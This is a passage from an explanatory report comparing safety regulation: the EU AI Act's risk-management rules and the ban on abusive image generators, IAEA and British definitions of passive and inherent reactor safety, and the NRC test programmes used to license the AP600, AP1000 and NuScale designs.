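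The qualifier "technically feasible" also leaves room for argument. The final text is less demanding than the Commission's original proposal, which asked providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible". The remaining risk only has to be judged acceptable. Still, a provider would struggle to call a method infeasible once other developers had shown that it works, much as a machine design can become unjustifiable when a safer one appears.

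Providers must test even a well-designed high-risk system before they put it on the market, using measures and thresholds they have defined in advance.

Article 9 applies only to AI systems with high-risk uses, such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and to some AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A general-purpose model does not count as high-risk just because it could help someone make a biological weapon, and separate rules apply to such models.

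Article 9 also does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

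Under the Omnibus, Article 9 of the AI Act will not apply directly to AI in machines, so the Commission must add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use harmonised standards under the AI Act to gain the presumption of conformity. In its memorandum, the UK government expects few machines to be affected at present.

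The Omnibus also deals directly with one harmful AI capability. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems without adequate safeguards that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material without significant technical modification.

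The European Union's recitals, which explain the law, list data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails and content filters as possible safeguards but do not rank them. Providers may also continue to develop the underlying technical capabilities. A machine maker must try to remove the hazard first, but under this ban an AI provider can leave the capability in place if the other safeguards are good enough.

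## How do nuclear authorities define and rank inherent and passive safety?

By the late 1980s, reactor designers were describing new plants as inherently safe, passively safe or walkaway safe. They usually didn't define these terms, and some of their definitions contradicted each other. Specialists met in Västerås, Sweden, in 1988 to agree on meanings, and the IAEA published the result in 1991 as technical document TECDOC-626.

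The drafters wanted engineers to be able to classify a system quickly by looking at how it works. They avoided numerical thresholds because whether a plant meets one depends on the assumptions and computer programs used in the calculation. The definitions also had to pass a "sanity test", which required that no one applying them with only the knowledge available before the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl could have described either plant as inherently safe.

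### What a reactor would have to eliminate

A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms in a chain reaction, in which each split releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The fragments, called fission products, are radioactive and keep giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. This decay heat is a small share of the reactor's full power, but it can melt the fuel if nothing carries it away.

The hazards on the IAEA list are fission products and their decay heat, a surge in the chain reaction, and the energy that high temperatures, high pressures and chemical reactions can release. An inherently safe plant would have to be free of all of them, which the drafters thought impossible for a reactor of practical size. They therefore advised against calling a whole plant or reactor inherently safe without qualification.

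A design can still have an inherent safety characteristic with respect to one hazard, but only if no change of any kind, inside or outside the plant, could make that hazard a safety concern. The IAEA describes this as deterministic rather than probabilistic safety, so an analyst has no failure probability to estimate.

The nuclear definition draws on Kletz's work but is narrower than the one chemical engineers use. Chemical engineers would call a reactor holding half the usual quantity of fission products inherently safer, but under the nuclear definition it would have no inherent safety characteristic, because the hazard would still be there.

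### Passive systems need no outside input

Where a hazard remains, engineers add equipment to prevent or contain accidents. The first draft from Västerås defined passive equipment as having no moving parts, but this led to arguments over exceptions. The group agreed to call a rupture disc passive, even though this thin plate moves when it bursts at a set pressure. They disagreed about check valves, which let fluid through in only one direction, mainly because some members doubted that the valves were reliable enough.

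The drafters decided to classify equipment by how it works and treat reliability separately. Passive and active equipment can both be reliable or unreliable, depending on how well they are designed, manufactured and maintained. Under the final definition, a passive component needs no external input to operate.

A safety system that has to act needs a signal to start it, a force to change its state and a way to keep working afterwards. A passive system supplies all three itself. In a spring-loaded relief valve, for example, rising pressure is the signal and also pushes the valve open.

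Passive safety rules out some causes of failure, such as a power cut or an operator who does nothing. It does not rule out mechanical or structural failure or, as the IAEA notes, wilful human interference. The IAEA keeps sabotage separate from mistakes, and defines "foolproof" to cover only well-intentioned faulty actions. Deliberate interference matters even more for an AI model with public weights.

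### Four categories of passivity

The IAEA document sorts passive systems into four categories according to what they do without.

| Category | Outside signal | Outside power | Moving mechanical parts | Moving fluid | Reactor example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | No | Metal cladding around the fuel |
| B | No | No | No | Yes | Cooling by natural circulation |
| C | No | No | Yes | Sometimes | Pressurised water tank with a check valve |
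| D | Yes | No, stored energy only | Usually | Usually | Gravity-fed cooling water behind a battery-powered valve |

Category A covers safety features that work without anything having to happen. For example, cladding keeps fission products in simply by surrounding the fuel. A shut-down reactor may also lose heat to surrounding structures by conduction and radiation alone.

Category B allows a fluid to move, provided the accident conditions drive the flow. One example is a heat exchanger in a pool of water. Water heated by the fuel becomes less dense and rises to the exchanger, transfers its heat to the pool, then sinks back to the reactor. The circulation needs no pump or valve and continues as long as the temperature difference is large enough.

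Category C adds moving parts. One example is an accumulator, a tank of water under gas pressure that is connected to the reactor through a check valve. During normal operation, the reactor's higher pressure holds the valve shut. If a pipe breaks and the reactor's pressure falls below the tank's, the water pushes the valve open and flows in.

In category D, which the IAEA calls "passive execution/active initiation", an outside signal starts a process that then runs passively. For example, instruments might detect a fault and open a battery-powered valve, letting water run down into the reactor under gravity. Category D also includes control rods that fall into the reactor on a signal and stop the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons.

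Category D comes with conditions, because otherwise almost any system that used gravity somewhere could qualify:

- The energy must come from a store, such as a battery, compressed gas or raised water, and not from a running generator.
- The only active components may be controls, instruments and valves.
- A valve that starts the system must work in a single action, using stored energy.
- The system may not depend on a person to start it.

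A cooling system therefore fails the test if it waits for an operator to press a button or uses a pump that runs on a diesel generator. The drafters include a gravity-fed system with valves that break open on demand as an example, but only if there is a suitable process for qualifying the mechanism that opens the valves, which means demonstrating that it will work in accident conditions.

### Passive does not mean reliable

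The word "passive" suggests superior performance, but the IAEA warns against assuming this without evaluation. A passive feature is not necessarily reliable, and even a reliable one may be inadequate for its task. For example, a natural-circulation loop might never break down and still remove too little heat. Engineers also have to consider corrosion, slow deformation of materials and how they will test the equipment.

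A system in a lower category is not necessarily worse, because the categories show only how far a design applies the passive principle. Operators can adjust active equipment precisely, which may help them manage an accident.

This warning became more relevant as passive features spread. The IAEA's *Design Features to Achieve Defence in Depth in Small and Medium Sized Reactors* (2009) counted more than 45 innovative designs under development in 2008, nearly all of which relied strongly on inherent and passive features. A reviewer therefore learns little from the label "inherent" or "passive" and has to examine how well each feature works.

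### The British ranking

TECDOC-626 defines terms but gives regulators no order of preference. Inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judge safety cases using its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), which are mostly guidance, not law. The key engineering principles, numbered EKP.1 to EKP.5, start with removing hazards.

ONR's principle EKP.1 makes an inherently safe design the underlying aim, as far as the facility's purpose allows. ONR gives the example of a "criticality safe" vessel, in which a chain reaction cannot start, perhaps because the vessel is so narrow that too many neutrons escape. Designers can also reduce the amount of harmful material, keep it in a less harmful form and minimise the energy in the process. These measures are close to the chemical engineers' strategies of minimising and moderating. A power reactor cannot rule out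 a chain reaction, because it needs one to produce power.

Under EKP.2, a plant should tolerate faults. A failure should move the plant towards a safer state or make no significant difference, and if neither is possible, conditions should worsen only slowly. EKP.3 requires defence in depth, usually in five levels that run from fault prevention to emergency response outside the site. Under EKP.4, the designer analyses possible faults to identify the safety functions the plant needs, such as cooling the fuel.

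EKP.5 then covers the measures that perform those functions. They should come from as near the top of this list as possible:

1. Passive measures that do not rely on control systems, active safety systems or people.
2. Active engineered measures that start automatically.
3. Active engineered measures that someone has to start.
4. Administrative measures, such as operating procedures.
5. Measures that mitigate the harm, such as filtering a radioactive release.

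Inherent safety is not on this list because a hazard the designer has removed needs no safety measure. According to a note under the list, choosing an item near the top does not rule out lower items that contribute to defence in depth. An operator with a passive cooling system may therefore still need an active one.

Read literally, the first item excludes category D systems, since they wait for a signal from a control system. The draft of a proposed new edition, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), addresses this problem by describing a range of passive measures, from fixed radiation shielding to passive systems with an active start. It also drops mitigation from the ranking. ONR (2026) consulted on the draft from 27 July to 18 September and plans to publish the final version by the end of the year.

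The draft says that measures with many passive aspects are generally "expected to be more reliable" than those with fewer. The IAEA had refused to infer that a device is reliable because it is passive. These positions are compatible if the draft is describing what usually happens and the IAEA was referring to any particular device. Inspectors need evidence about the particular device, and the current ONR principles call for a physical demonstration that equipment can do its job under the conditions described in the safety case.

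### How much an operator must spend

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this reducing risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The duty shapes how inspectors apply all the engineering principles, so an operator does not have to choose the most passive design regardless of cost.

ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors, explains the test. The operator weighs the money, time and trouble a measure would take against the reduction in risk, and may reject the measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. A measure may therefore be compulsory even if the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the benefit. Whether the operator can afford the measure makes no difference.

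The law sets no figure for gross disproportion. At a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive, suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about two where the risk was low and around ten where it was higher. With a factor of ten, an operator could reject a measure that would prevent £1 million of expected harm as too expensive only if it cost more than about £10 million. Such calculations can support a decision, but ONR does not accept them as the whole argument.

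Inspectors mainly ask what more the operator could do to reduce the risk, and why the operator should not do it. The operator should start with the safest option, preferring to eliminate a hazard, then to reduce it, then to control it. This is stricter than New Jersey's rule for chemical plants.

Following established good practice is usually enough for familiar equipment, but it is only a starting point for novel equipment, which the operator has to justify in more detail.

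### Explosive valves in a passive reactor

ONR inspectors faced a novel case in the AP1000, an American reactor, designed by Westinghouse, that has passive emergency cooling. The design has 12 squib valves. To open one, an electrical signal ignites a small explosive charge, and the expanding gas drives a piston that shears a metal cap off the end of a pipe. Some of the valves release pressure from the reactor, while others let cooling water flow in. They closely match the break-open valves in the IAEA's category D example, and their opening mechanism likewise has to be qualified.

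When the main assessment of the design ended in 2011, 51 issues remained open, and one concerned these valves. Westinghouse had not supplied enough evidence to justify choosing them or to show that they could work. The company returned to the process in 2014. ONR's *GDA close-out for the AP1000 reactor* (2017), an inspector's report, describes how the issue was resolved.

The inspector listed the key engineering principles among the standards for the assessment, but judged the choice of valve by asking what more Westinghouse could do and why doing more was not reasonably practicable. Westinghouse had narrowed eight types of valve to a gate valve driven by a motor, a gate valve driven by compressed air, and the squib valve. It compared them on factors such as reliability, development risk, cost, and how operators would test and maintain them. The inspector accepted this range of options as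 appropriate.

The British nuclear industry had no standards for explosive components, so the inspector allowed an approach based on standards from other hazardous industries. Westinghouse used American military and aerospace standards. The inspector then sampled the valve specifications, the results of prototype and qualification tests, and records of how the company had corrected faults. Westinghouse claimed that a valve would fail to open 5.8 times in 10,000 demands, whereas an inherent safety characteristic would have no failure rate.

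ONR paid particular attention to three concerns. The qualification tests had to provide enough data to justify the claimed reliability. Operators needed a way to check the valves throughout a 60-year design life, even though opening a valve destroys part of it. And a valve might fire unnecessarily, possibly with the reactor at full pressure, and cause a loss of cooling water.

Westinghouse added a device to the British version to block such unwanted openings. In a separate assessment, ONR accepted that accidents caused by these openings now fell outside the design basis, the set of faults that a plant's main safety systems must be able to handle.

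The inspector closed the squib valve issue in March 2017 but left six findings for any future operator of the reactor to address. The operator would have to test the explosive mechanisms as built, support their reliability figures and look for signs of ageing. The design assessment therefore gave the valves credit before some of the evidence was available.

### Practical elimination

Some reactor accidents could release so much radioactive material, or release it so quickly, that designers cannot show they could limit the consequences. Under the IAEA's design requirements, plants must "practically eliminate" the conditions that would lead to such releases. According to a 2023 IAEA report on how countries apply these requirements, a condition counts as practically eliminated if it is physically impossible or if the designer can show with a high level of confidence that it is extremely unlikely.

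An argument that an accident is physically impossible cannot rely on active components, because they can always fail. One argument that could succeed concerns the boron that many reactors dissolve in their cooling water to absorb neutrons. A large volume of water without boron could make the chain reaction surge. If the tanks connected to the reactor hold too little unborated water to cause a surge, they cannot start this accident, however the pumps and valves operate. The argument would no longer hold if someone connected a large enough tank. According to the IAEA, this kind of argument works in practice only in very specific cases.

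Most arguments therefore take the second route, and combine several kinds of evidence. Suppose that the fuel melts and bursts out of the reactor vessel under high pressure. The spray could overheat the air in the containment, the strong building that keeps radioactive material in. To show that this is extremely unlikely, designers might take these steps:

1. They work out which accidents would place the greatest demand on the system for lowering the pressure, such as a power cut in which every diesel generator also fails.
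2. They install a pressure-lowering system that is separate from the ordinary relief valves and can run on batteries.
3. They limit the openings through which molten fuel could reach the rest of the containment.
4. They analyse whether, if the pressure stayed high, hot gases would make a pipe give way before the vessel did.
5. They calculate the probability that remains.

Several countries and companies have set targets for that last number. China recommends one in 10 million per reactor per year (10⁻⁷) as a supplementary check on each accident sequence. Hitachi-GE used the same figure for each category of release from one of its reactors, and one in a million (10⁻⁶) for all large releases combined. These two targets are consistent, since ten categories at 10⁻⁷ add up to 10⁻⁶. If 400 reactors each just met the combined target, the expected frequency would be one large release every 2,500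 years (400 × 10⁻⁶ per year).

Such a figure is generally not enough to prove practical elimination. The targets in the IAEA report cover only accidents that begin inside the plant, partly because there may not be enough data to estimate how often the most extreme floods or earthquakes will strike a site. The 2011 Fukushima accident, by contrast, began with an earthquake and a tsunami. Designers must therefore also show that the protective layers are sufficient, robust and independent of each other.

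The draft British principles would add practical elimination to the key principles that inspectors apply. Unless an accident sequence is physically impossible, ONR would expect both a probability calculation and an engineering argument, though it accepts that this may be excessive for some less hazardous facilities.

Once a condition has been shown to be practically eliminated, the safety analysis can treat it as one that will not occur. This does not automatically justify relaxing other safeguards. The IAEA report regards practical elimination as part of defence in depth, so a plant must still have features to prevent and limit a core melt, and effective emergency arrangements on and off the site.

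## What tests did the US regulator require before crediting passive reactors?

Before British inspectors questioned the AP1000's explosive valves, Westinghouse had persuaded the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that gravity and natural circulation could cool the reactor after an accident. Much of the evidence came from tests for a smaller design, the AP600, which nobody built. Westinghouse tested the AP600's safety features separately and then together, mostly in scale models with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel.

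### A rule that singles out passive designs

US federal regulation 10 CFR 50.43(e) sets the standard of proof for reactors that differ significantly from the water-cooled designs licensed before 1997. It also covers any design that uses "simplified, inherent, passive, or other innovative means" to perform its safety functions, so a water-cooled reactor of a familiar type can fall under the rule because its emergency cooling is passive.

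The text in eCFR's *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications* offers two routes to approval. On the first, the applicant has to meet three demands:

1. Analysis, tests, experience or a combination of them demonstrates the performance of each safety feature.
2. The same kinds of evidence show that the features' effects on one another are acceptable.
3. Enough data exist on the features to check the computer programs used in the safety analysis, over a sufficient range of normal operation, disturbances and specified accidents.

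The second route is acceptable testing of a prototype plant over the same range of conditions. The NRC may impose extra requirements on the prototype's location, safety features and operation to protect people from accidents during the tests.

Analysis alone could satisfy the first demand, but the third is harder to satisfy that way. Engineers analyse reactor accidents with computer programs called codes, and a code that works well for pumped cooling may be wrong about a slow flow driven by gravity, so the applicant needs measurements to compare with the code's predictions.

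The AP600 predates section 50.43(e). Westinghouse applied in June 1992 for a design certification, which approves a standard design before anyone proposes to build it at a particular site. NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation Report Related to Certification of the AP600 Standard Design* (1998) records that the company applied under Subpart B of 10 CFR Part 52. At the time, section 52.47(b)(2) of that subpart contained essentially the same requirements, which NRC moved to section 50.43(e) in 2007.

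### How the AP600 cools itself after a pipe break

The AP600 is a pressurised water reactor, which keeps its cooling water liquid at about 155 bar. It would have produced 1,933 megawatts of heat and at least 600 megawatts of electricity. If a small pipe breaks, water escapes and the pressure falls. The control system then shuts down the chain reaction and starts a sequence that needs no pumps:

1. Valves open below two core makeup tanks, which stand above the reactor and are full of cold water. A pipe from the reactor's cooling circuit keeps the top of each tank at reactor pressure, so the water can sink into the reactor even before the pressure has dropped. Hot water replaces it at first, and later steam does.
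2. Other valves connect the circuit to a heat exchanger inside a large tank of refuelling water, and natural circulation carries heat from the reactor to the tank.
3. As the makeup tanks empty, their falling water level triggers the automatic depressurisation system. Its first three stages release steam into the refuelling tank through a perforated pipe called a sparger. When the reactor's pressure is low enough, the gas-pressurised accumulators push in more water.
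4. A fourth stage opens large vents from the circuit directly into the containment, which brings the reactor close to the containment's own pressure.
5. The refuelling tank drains into the reactor by gravity, through check valves.
6. Once that tank is low, water that has collected at the bottom of the containment flows back into the reactor, also by gravity.

The water boils in the reactor and leaves as steam, which condenses on the inside of the steel containment and runs back down. Water from a tank on the roof flows over the outside of the steel and evaporates, and the air rising between the containment and the surrounding concrete building carries the heat into the atmosphere.

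In the IAEA's terms, much of this is category D, because signals open the valves and natural forces do the rest.

Those forces are weak. A column of cold water 10 metres high exerts a pressure of only about 1 bar. If the vents left the reactor 1 bar above the containment's pressure, water from a tank 10 metres up would not flow in. Natural circulation is weaker still. In a loop 10 metres high, with the water on the hot side 10% lighter than on the cold side, the driving pressure is about 0.1 bar. Designers of a pumped system can overcome unexpected friction with a bigger pump, an option that a gravity-driven system lacks.

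Small effects therefore matter more than in a plant with pumps. Check valves are an example, and some of the specialists at Västerås had already doubted their reliability. According to its *AP1000 Design Control Document*, Westinghouse measured how the valves opened, singly and in series, under the low pressures expected from a draining tank, and reviewed how utilities' existing valves had performed in similar conditions.

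### Testing the parts

Westinghouse chose its safety tests by looking for features that existing reactors lacked and for which no directly applicable data existed. Westinghouse's *Conclusions and Application of Scaling Studies* (2001) summarises the whole programme. These were the main tests of individual features:

| Feature | Scale | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Core makeup tank | 1/8 diameter, 1/2 height | See whether condensing steam disturbs the draining |
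| Depressurisation valves and sparger | Full size, one of two flow paths | Confirm capacity and measure forces on the refuelling tank |
| Heat exchanger | Three full-length tubes | Measure heat removal and mixing in the refuelling tank |
| Containment cooling | 1/8 | Measure condensation inside and evaporation outside |
| Water on the containment dome | Full-size section, one-eighth of the dome | See how much of the steel the water covers |
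| Effect of wind on cooling air | 1/100, 1/30 and 1/800 | Check that wind does not obstruct the flow |

Steam has to enter the top of the makeup tank for the water to leave, but some of it condenses on the cold walls and water, a problem that pumped systems do not have. A diffuser, a short capped pipe with holes in its side, spread the incoming steam and limited mixing to roughly the top 30 centimetres of water. The tank drained much as simple equations predicted.

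One diffuser deformed before the main tests began. Westinghouse traced the damage to repeated strain from forcing hot, high-pressure steam into an empty tank, a harsher condition than any in the design basis. Other diffusers survived the more realistic tests. The company also used this model to choose the level sensors, which matter because the water level in the tank triggers depressurisation.

In the first depressurisation tests, engineers blew steam through a full-size sparger into a pool. Later tests at Casaccia, in Italy, added the real arrangement of valves and pipes and used both steam and hot water. These later tests produced smaller forces on the pool, so basing the tank's design on the earlier figures was cautious.

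The heat exchanger test confirmed the size Westinghouse had chosen for the exchanger. The water in the refuelling tank mixed well, and the company concluded that the tank would absorb heat for about two hours before releasing steam into the containment.

Spreading water over the outside of the containment was harder. In an early experiment on a painted steel plate 2.4 metres long, most of the water from a single outlet ran down in a strip about 30 centimetres wide. On the full-size section of dome, water covered more than 65% of the surface at high flow but less than 40% at low flow. Low flow matters because the roof tank delivers less water as the days pass. Westinghouse needed a device to spread the water, and tested the device's final design with the spreading channels tilted and with some drainage holes blocked.

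Other containment tests led to changes in the building. In a one-sixth-scale model of a slice of the air passage, rounding the inlet and streamlining the supports cut the resistance to air flow by 45%. Wind tunnel tests showed that inlets near the top of the side walls worked better than inlets on the roof, where wind could suck air the wrong way. Further tests added a cooling tower, an escarpment and a river valley. The tower made the pressure fluctuate more, but the average pressure still pushed air in the right direction.

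The one-eighth-scale containment was a steel vessel about 6 metres high. Measured heat removal agreed well with predictions whether the outside was wet or dry, but the steam flow was too low and too steady to represent the first violent release after a pipe break. Westinghouse therefore relied on the vessel's measurements of steady cooling and did not treat the vessel as a scale model of that release.

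### Testing the whole system

Tests of separate parts cannot satisfy the requirement on interdependent effects. In the AP600, for example, the makeup tanks determine when the depressurisation system starts, and that system heats a tank of water that the reactor will need later.

Westinghouse ran integral tests for its AP600 reactor, in which many safety features work together in a scaled model of the whole system. It concentrated on small pipe breaks because these involve nearly every passive feature. In a large break, the AP600 behaves much like an ordinary pressurised water reactor.

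The SPES-2 facility in Italy had the full height and pressure of the AP600 but was much narrower. It had about 500 instrument channels and used 97 electrically heated rods in place of fuel. Engineers simulated breaks in several pipes, ruptured steam generator tubes and a large break in a steam line. The core stayed under water in every test, including one in which an injection pipe broke completely and only the passive systems were working. Running the ordinary pumps as well added safety margin and did not interfere with the passive systems.

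A narrow model has more metal for each litre of water than the full-size plant, so its cold walls can condense too much steam. SPES-2's makeup tanks each had a thin vessel inside a thicker one, so that the thin inner wall condensed about the right amount. SPES-2 was also unsuitable for studying how the refuelling tank drains, because its fourth-stage vents were too large.

Tests at Oregon State University's Advanced Plant Experiment (APEX) covered that later period. The new facility was a quarter of the AP600's height and ran at low pressure, and some of its tests followed the accident well into long-term cooling. All the passive systems worked, and the core stayed covered in every accident within the design basis.

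APEX also produced unexpected behaviour. The flow oscillated during long-term cooling, and the makeup tanks refilled as steam condensed in them. Steam also condensed abruptly, on a minor scale, near the top of the reactor vessel, and the water in the main pipes settled into hot and cold layers. None of this uncovered the core, but an analyst who assumed smooth flow and well-mixed water would have missed these effects.

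### The arithmetic of a quarter-height model

A small model can mislead if its builders simply shrink everything by the same factor. APEX had 1/4 of the AP600's height and 1/192 of its volume, figures that *Results from the NRC AP600 testing program at the Oregon State University* also gives. The other scales follow from these two:

- **Area.** Volume is height times area, so the area scale is (1/192) ÷ (1/4) = 1/48.
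- **Velocity.** The speed that water gains by falling depends on the square root of the height, so the velocity scale is √(1/4) = 1/2.
- **Time.** Water travels a quarter of the distance at half the speed, so the time scale is (1/4) ÷ (1/2) = 1/2.
- **Power.** The flow of water is area times velocity, or (1/48) × (1/2) = 1/96. To heat each kilogram of water by the same amount, the power must also be 1/96.

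An event that would take two hours in the AP600 therefore takes one hour in APEX. This is consistent with the volume and flow scales, since a tank with 1/192 of the volume, draining at 1/96 of the flow rate, empties in half the time.

If decay heat is 2% of the reactor's full power, the AP600 produces 38.7 megawatts of it, so the heaters in APEX should supply 38.7 ÷ 96, or about 0.4 megawatts. If the builders had scaled the power by volume instead, they would have supplied half as much heat and made the cooling look better than it was.

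These ratios preserve the effects of gravity, but no small model preserves everything. A given mass of steam takes up far more space at low pressure than at high pressure, so APEX reliably represented the plant only once the plant's pressure had fallen to a similar level. SPES-2 had the right pressure for the earlier phases. Both facilities covered the transition to gravity injection, so engineers could compare the same phenomenon at two scales.

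### The regulator's own tests

The NRC supplemented Westinghouse's experiments by sponsoring further tests at APEX, after small changes to the depressurisation lines and improvements to the instruments. Westinghouse did not use these results in designing or licensing the AP600.

Many of these tests assumed more failures than a designer normally has to consider. In one, three of the four fourth-stage valves stayed shut. NRC also ran a series of ten tests to study how the core might become uncovered when the first three stages of depressurisation failed and only one or two of the fourth-stage valves opened. It followed up the oscillations in a separate series, and used a radioactive tracer to find out where nitrogen from the accumulators went.

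Engineers in Japan adapted a much larger facility, ROSA, to provide data for the NRC. ROSA matched the AP600's height and pressure but had about 1/30 of its volume. The 14 tests included pipe breaks and a complete loss of electrical power. APEX repeated some of the same accidents so the NRC could compare results from the two facilities.

Even ROSA did not match the AP600 exactly. Westinghouse changed the AP600 design just after ROSA's refuelling tank was installed, which left the tank about 34% too small. Water in the smaller tank would heat up faster, and its level would fall faster as the tank drained. One test measured the size of this effect.

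In 1998, NRC staff concluded from their evaluation and independent analyses that the AP600 met the applicable requirements. They had evidence from test facilities of different sizes and shapes, each with known faults.

### Extending the evidence to a larger reactor

Westinghouse then designed the AP1000, which produces about 3,400 megawatts of heat, roughly 1.76 times as much as the AP600. Building new test facilities would have been expensive. The company argued in two steps that the AP600 data were sufficient.

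Specialists from inside and outside Westinghouse first made phenomena identification and ranking tables, which list the physical processes that could affect the outcome of an accident, such as steam condensing in a tank, and rank their importance in each phase. The four tables for the AP1000 covered large breaks, small breaks with long-term cooling, other reactor accidents and the containment. The rankings were very similar to those for the AP600. The biggest difference concerned the hot legs, the pipes that carry hot water out of the reactor. After the fourth-stage vents opened, fast-moving steam in these pipes might drag liquid water out with it. This process, called entrainment, could remove water that the core needs.

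In the second step, the scaling analysis, engineers compared ratios between the test facilities and the new reactor, such as the heat produced per cubic metre of water. They compared the whole system first, then important local effects. If a ratio in the test is close to the ratio in the plant, the process should behave similarly despite the difference in size.

The AP1000 has more power for each unit of water in its cooling circuit than the AP600, which changes the timing of depressurisation. But Westinghouse found that, for each important phase, at least one of the two test facilities represented the AP1000 acceptably. SPES-2 covered the high-pressure phases and APEX the low-pressure ones. APEX was only marginal for one process, the draining of the pressuriser (the vessel that controls the circuit's pressure), but it matched the AP1000 better than it had matched the AP600. Westinghouse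 also reported that the separate tests of the makeup tank, valves and heat exchanger covered the AP1000's expected operating conditions.

Entrainment, in which steam carries water along with it, still needed new evidence. Oregon State modified APEX to represent the AP1000, and NRC sponsored eight tests there between June 2003 and July 2004. *APEX-AP1000 Confirmatory Testing To Support AP1000 Design Certification* (Welter, Bajorek and colleagues, 2005) reports that steam carried significant amounts of water into the depressurisation system, both while the fourth-stage valves were opening and afterwards. A code used to analyse the AP1000 therefore has to predict this water loss adequately or assume a loss at least as large.

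All eight tests went beyond the design basis, with two or more passive systems failing at once. When two of the four fourth-stage valves failed on the side of the plant without the pressuriser, the steam-water mixture in the core fell to a low level during certain breaks. Failures on that side also delayed gravity injection more than the same kind of failure on the pressuriser side.

The NRC certified the AP1000 in 2006, relying mostly on test data from the earlier AP600. The older data could be used only after an analysis of how the two reactors differed, and the most important difference was tested separately. A developer who wants to draw conclusions about a large AI model from tests of a smaller one would need a comparable argument.

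### Inherent characteristics under Part 53

The NRC finalised a new licensing framework, 10 CFR Part 53, in March 2026, more than a year before Congress's deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The framework took effect on 29 April. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path* explains that it is optional, so applicants may still use the older rules. Part 53 has fewer prescriptive design rules, which gives applicants more freedom in how they meet the safety criteria.

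Under Section 53.250(c), a safety analysis may not rely exclusively on a single engineered design feature, human action or programme of controls. This limit applies to events ranging from expected ones to very unlikely sequences, but not to design-basis accidents, which Part 53 handles separately.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked NRC to delete section 53.250, the defence-in-depth provision, as too prescriptive, but NRC (2026) refused in its response to public comments. It reasoned that the older rules build in defence in depth through detailed requirements for each layer, whereas an applicant under Part 53 could depart from it substantially without an explicit provision. NRC did add the word "exclusively", which it had mistakenly left out of the proposed rule, so a plant may rely heavily on one feature as long as its safety does not depend on that feature alone.

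The NRC also explained that the term "engineered design feature" does not rule out credit for inherent characteristics. In many reactors, for example, the chain reaction slows as the fuel gets hotter. An applicant may be able to count this effect even though it is a property of the fuel and not a piece of equipment.

Section 53.440(a) requires the applicant to provide evidence for each design feature, including any inherent characteristic that receives credit. The evidence can be analysis, test programmes, prototype testing, operating experience or a combination, much as in section 50.43(e). The defence-in-depth provisions also require the applicant to address uncertainty about how well the characteristic works.

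The Union of Concerned Scientists wanted a stricter rule, under which an inherent characteristic could not be the sole means of preventing or limiting an accident unless tests showed it was at least as reliable as engineered safety features. NRC said it agreed with limiting credit in this way, but it left the text unchanged and pointed to the existing provisions. These do not mention equal reliability, and they allow evidence other than tests. How strict the limit is will depend on what NRC's reviewers accept.

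### Credit for tests at other departments

The Department of Energy and the Department of War (formerly Defense) can authorise some reactors themselves, mainly for research, demonstration and national security. In April 2026, NRC proposed letting companies use results from those reactors as evidence when they apply for commercial licences. Jeremy Bowen, director of its Office of Advanced Reactors, said in an NRC statement that the agency would "build on that work, not repeat it".

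The NRC finalised the rule on 22 October after receiving 136 comment submissions, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026). The rule adds paragraph (f) to section 50.43 and a matching option to section 53.440, which let an applicant cite an earlier authorisation as evidence that a design can perform its safety functions.

The standard of proof in section 50.43(e) stays the same. NRC's final rule requires applicants to identify how the earlier authorisation meets its regulations, including that section. They must also address any change in the design, the site, the hazards or the assumptions behind the earlier safety case. Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026) reports that NRC then issued voluntary guidance on 23 November, which sets out the requirements in selected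 areas.

A demonstration reactor can provide data from real nuclear fuel, which APEX and SPES-2 could not. But months of uneventful running would reveal little about a pipe break, so the value of the department's earlier work depends on which conditions it tested. If the commercial version is larger, the applicant also faces the problem Westinghouse had with the AP1000.

The rule carries out part of a May 2025 executive order by President Trump, which calls for NRC's reviews of such designs to focus on new risks and not revisit those the departments have already addressed. Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) notes that Trump's orders also required NRC to finish approving new designs within 18 months, and that critics accused the administration of reducing the agency's independence. For the AP600, NRC ran its own tests, separate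 from Westinghouse's. Under the new rule, it will have to judge how far it can rely on another department's results without repeating the work.

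## Which requirements were relaxed for passive reactors, and where was credit withheld?

NuScale Power asked the NRC for 17 exemptions when it applied to certify a small reactor that cools itself without pumps. The NRC granted all 17 and certified the design in 2023, but left three safety issues for later applicants to resolve. The NRC's experts disagreed about another problem, the movement of boron in the cooling water, and NuScale later changed the design to address it.

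### A reactor in a pool

The plant has up to 12 reactor modules in one building. Each module is a reactor vessel inside a compact steel containment, which stands partly under water in a shared pool below ground level (NRC, 2023). A module produces 160 megawatts of heat, about a twelfth as much as the AP600, and 50 megawatts of electricity.

Water circulates naturally even in normal operation. The core heats it, and it rises through a central chimney called the riser, passes over the steam generators and sinks through the downcomer, the ring-shaped space around the riser.

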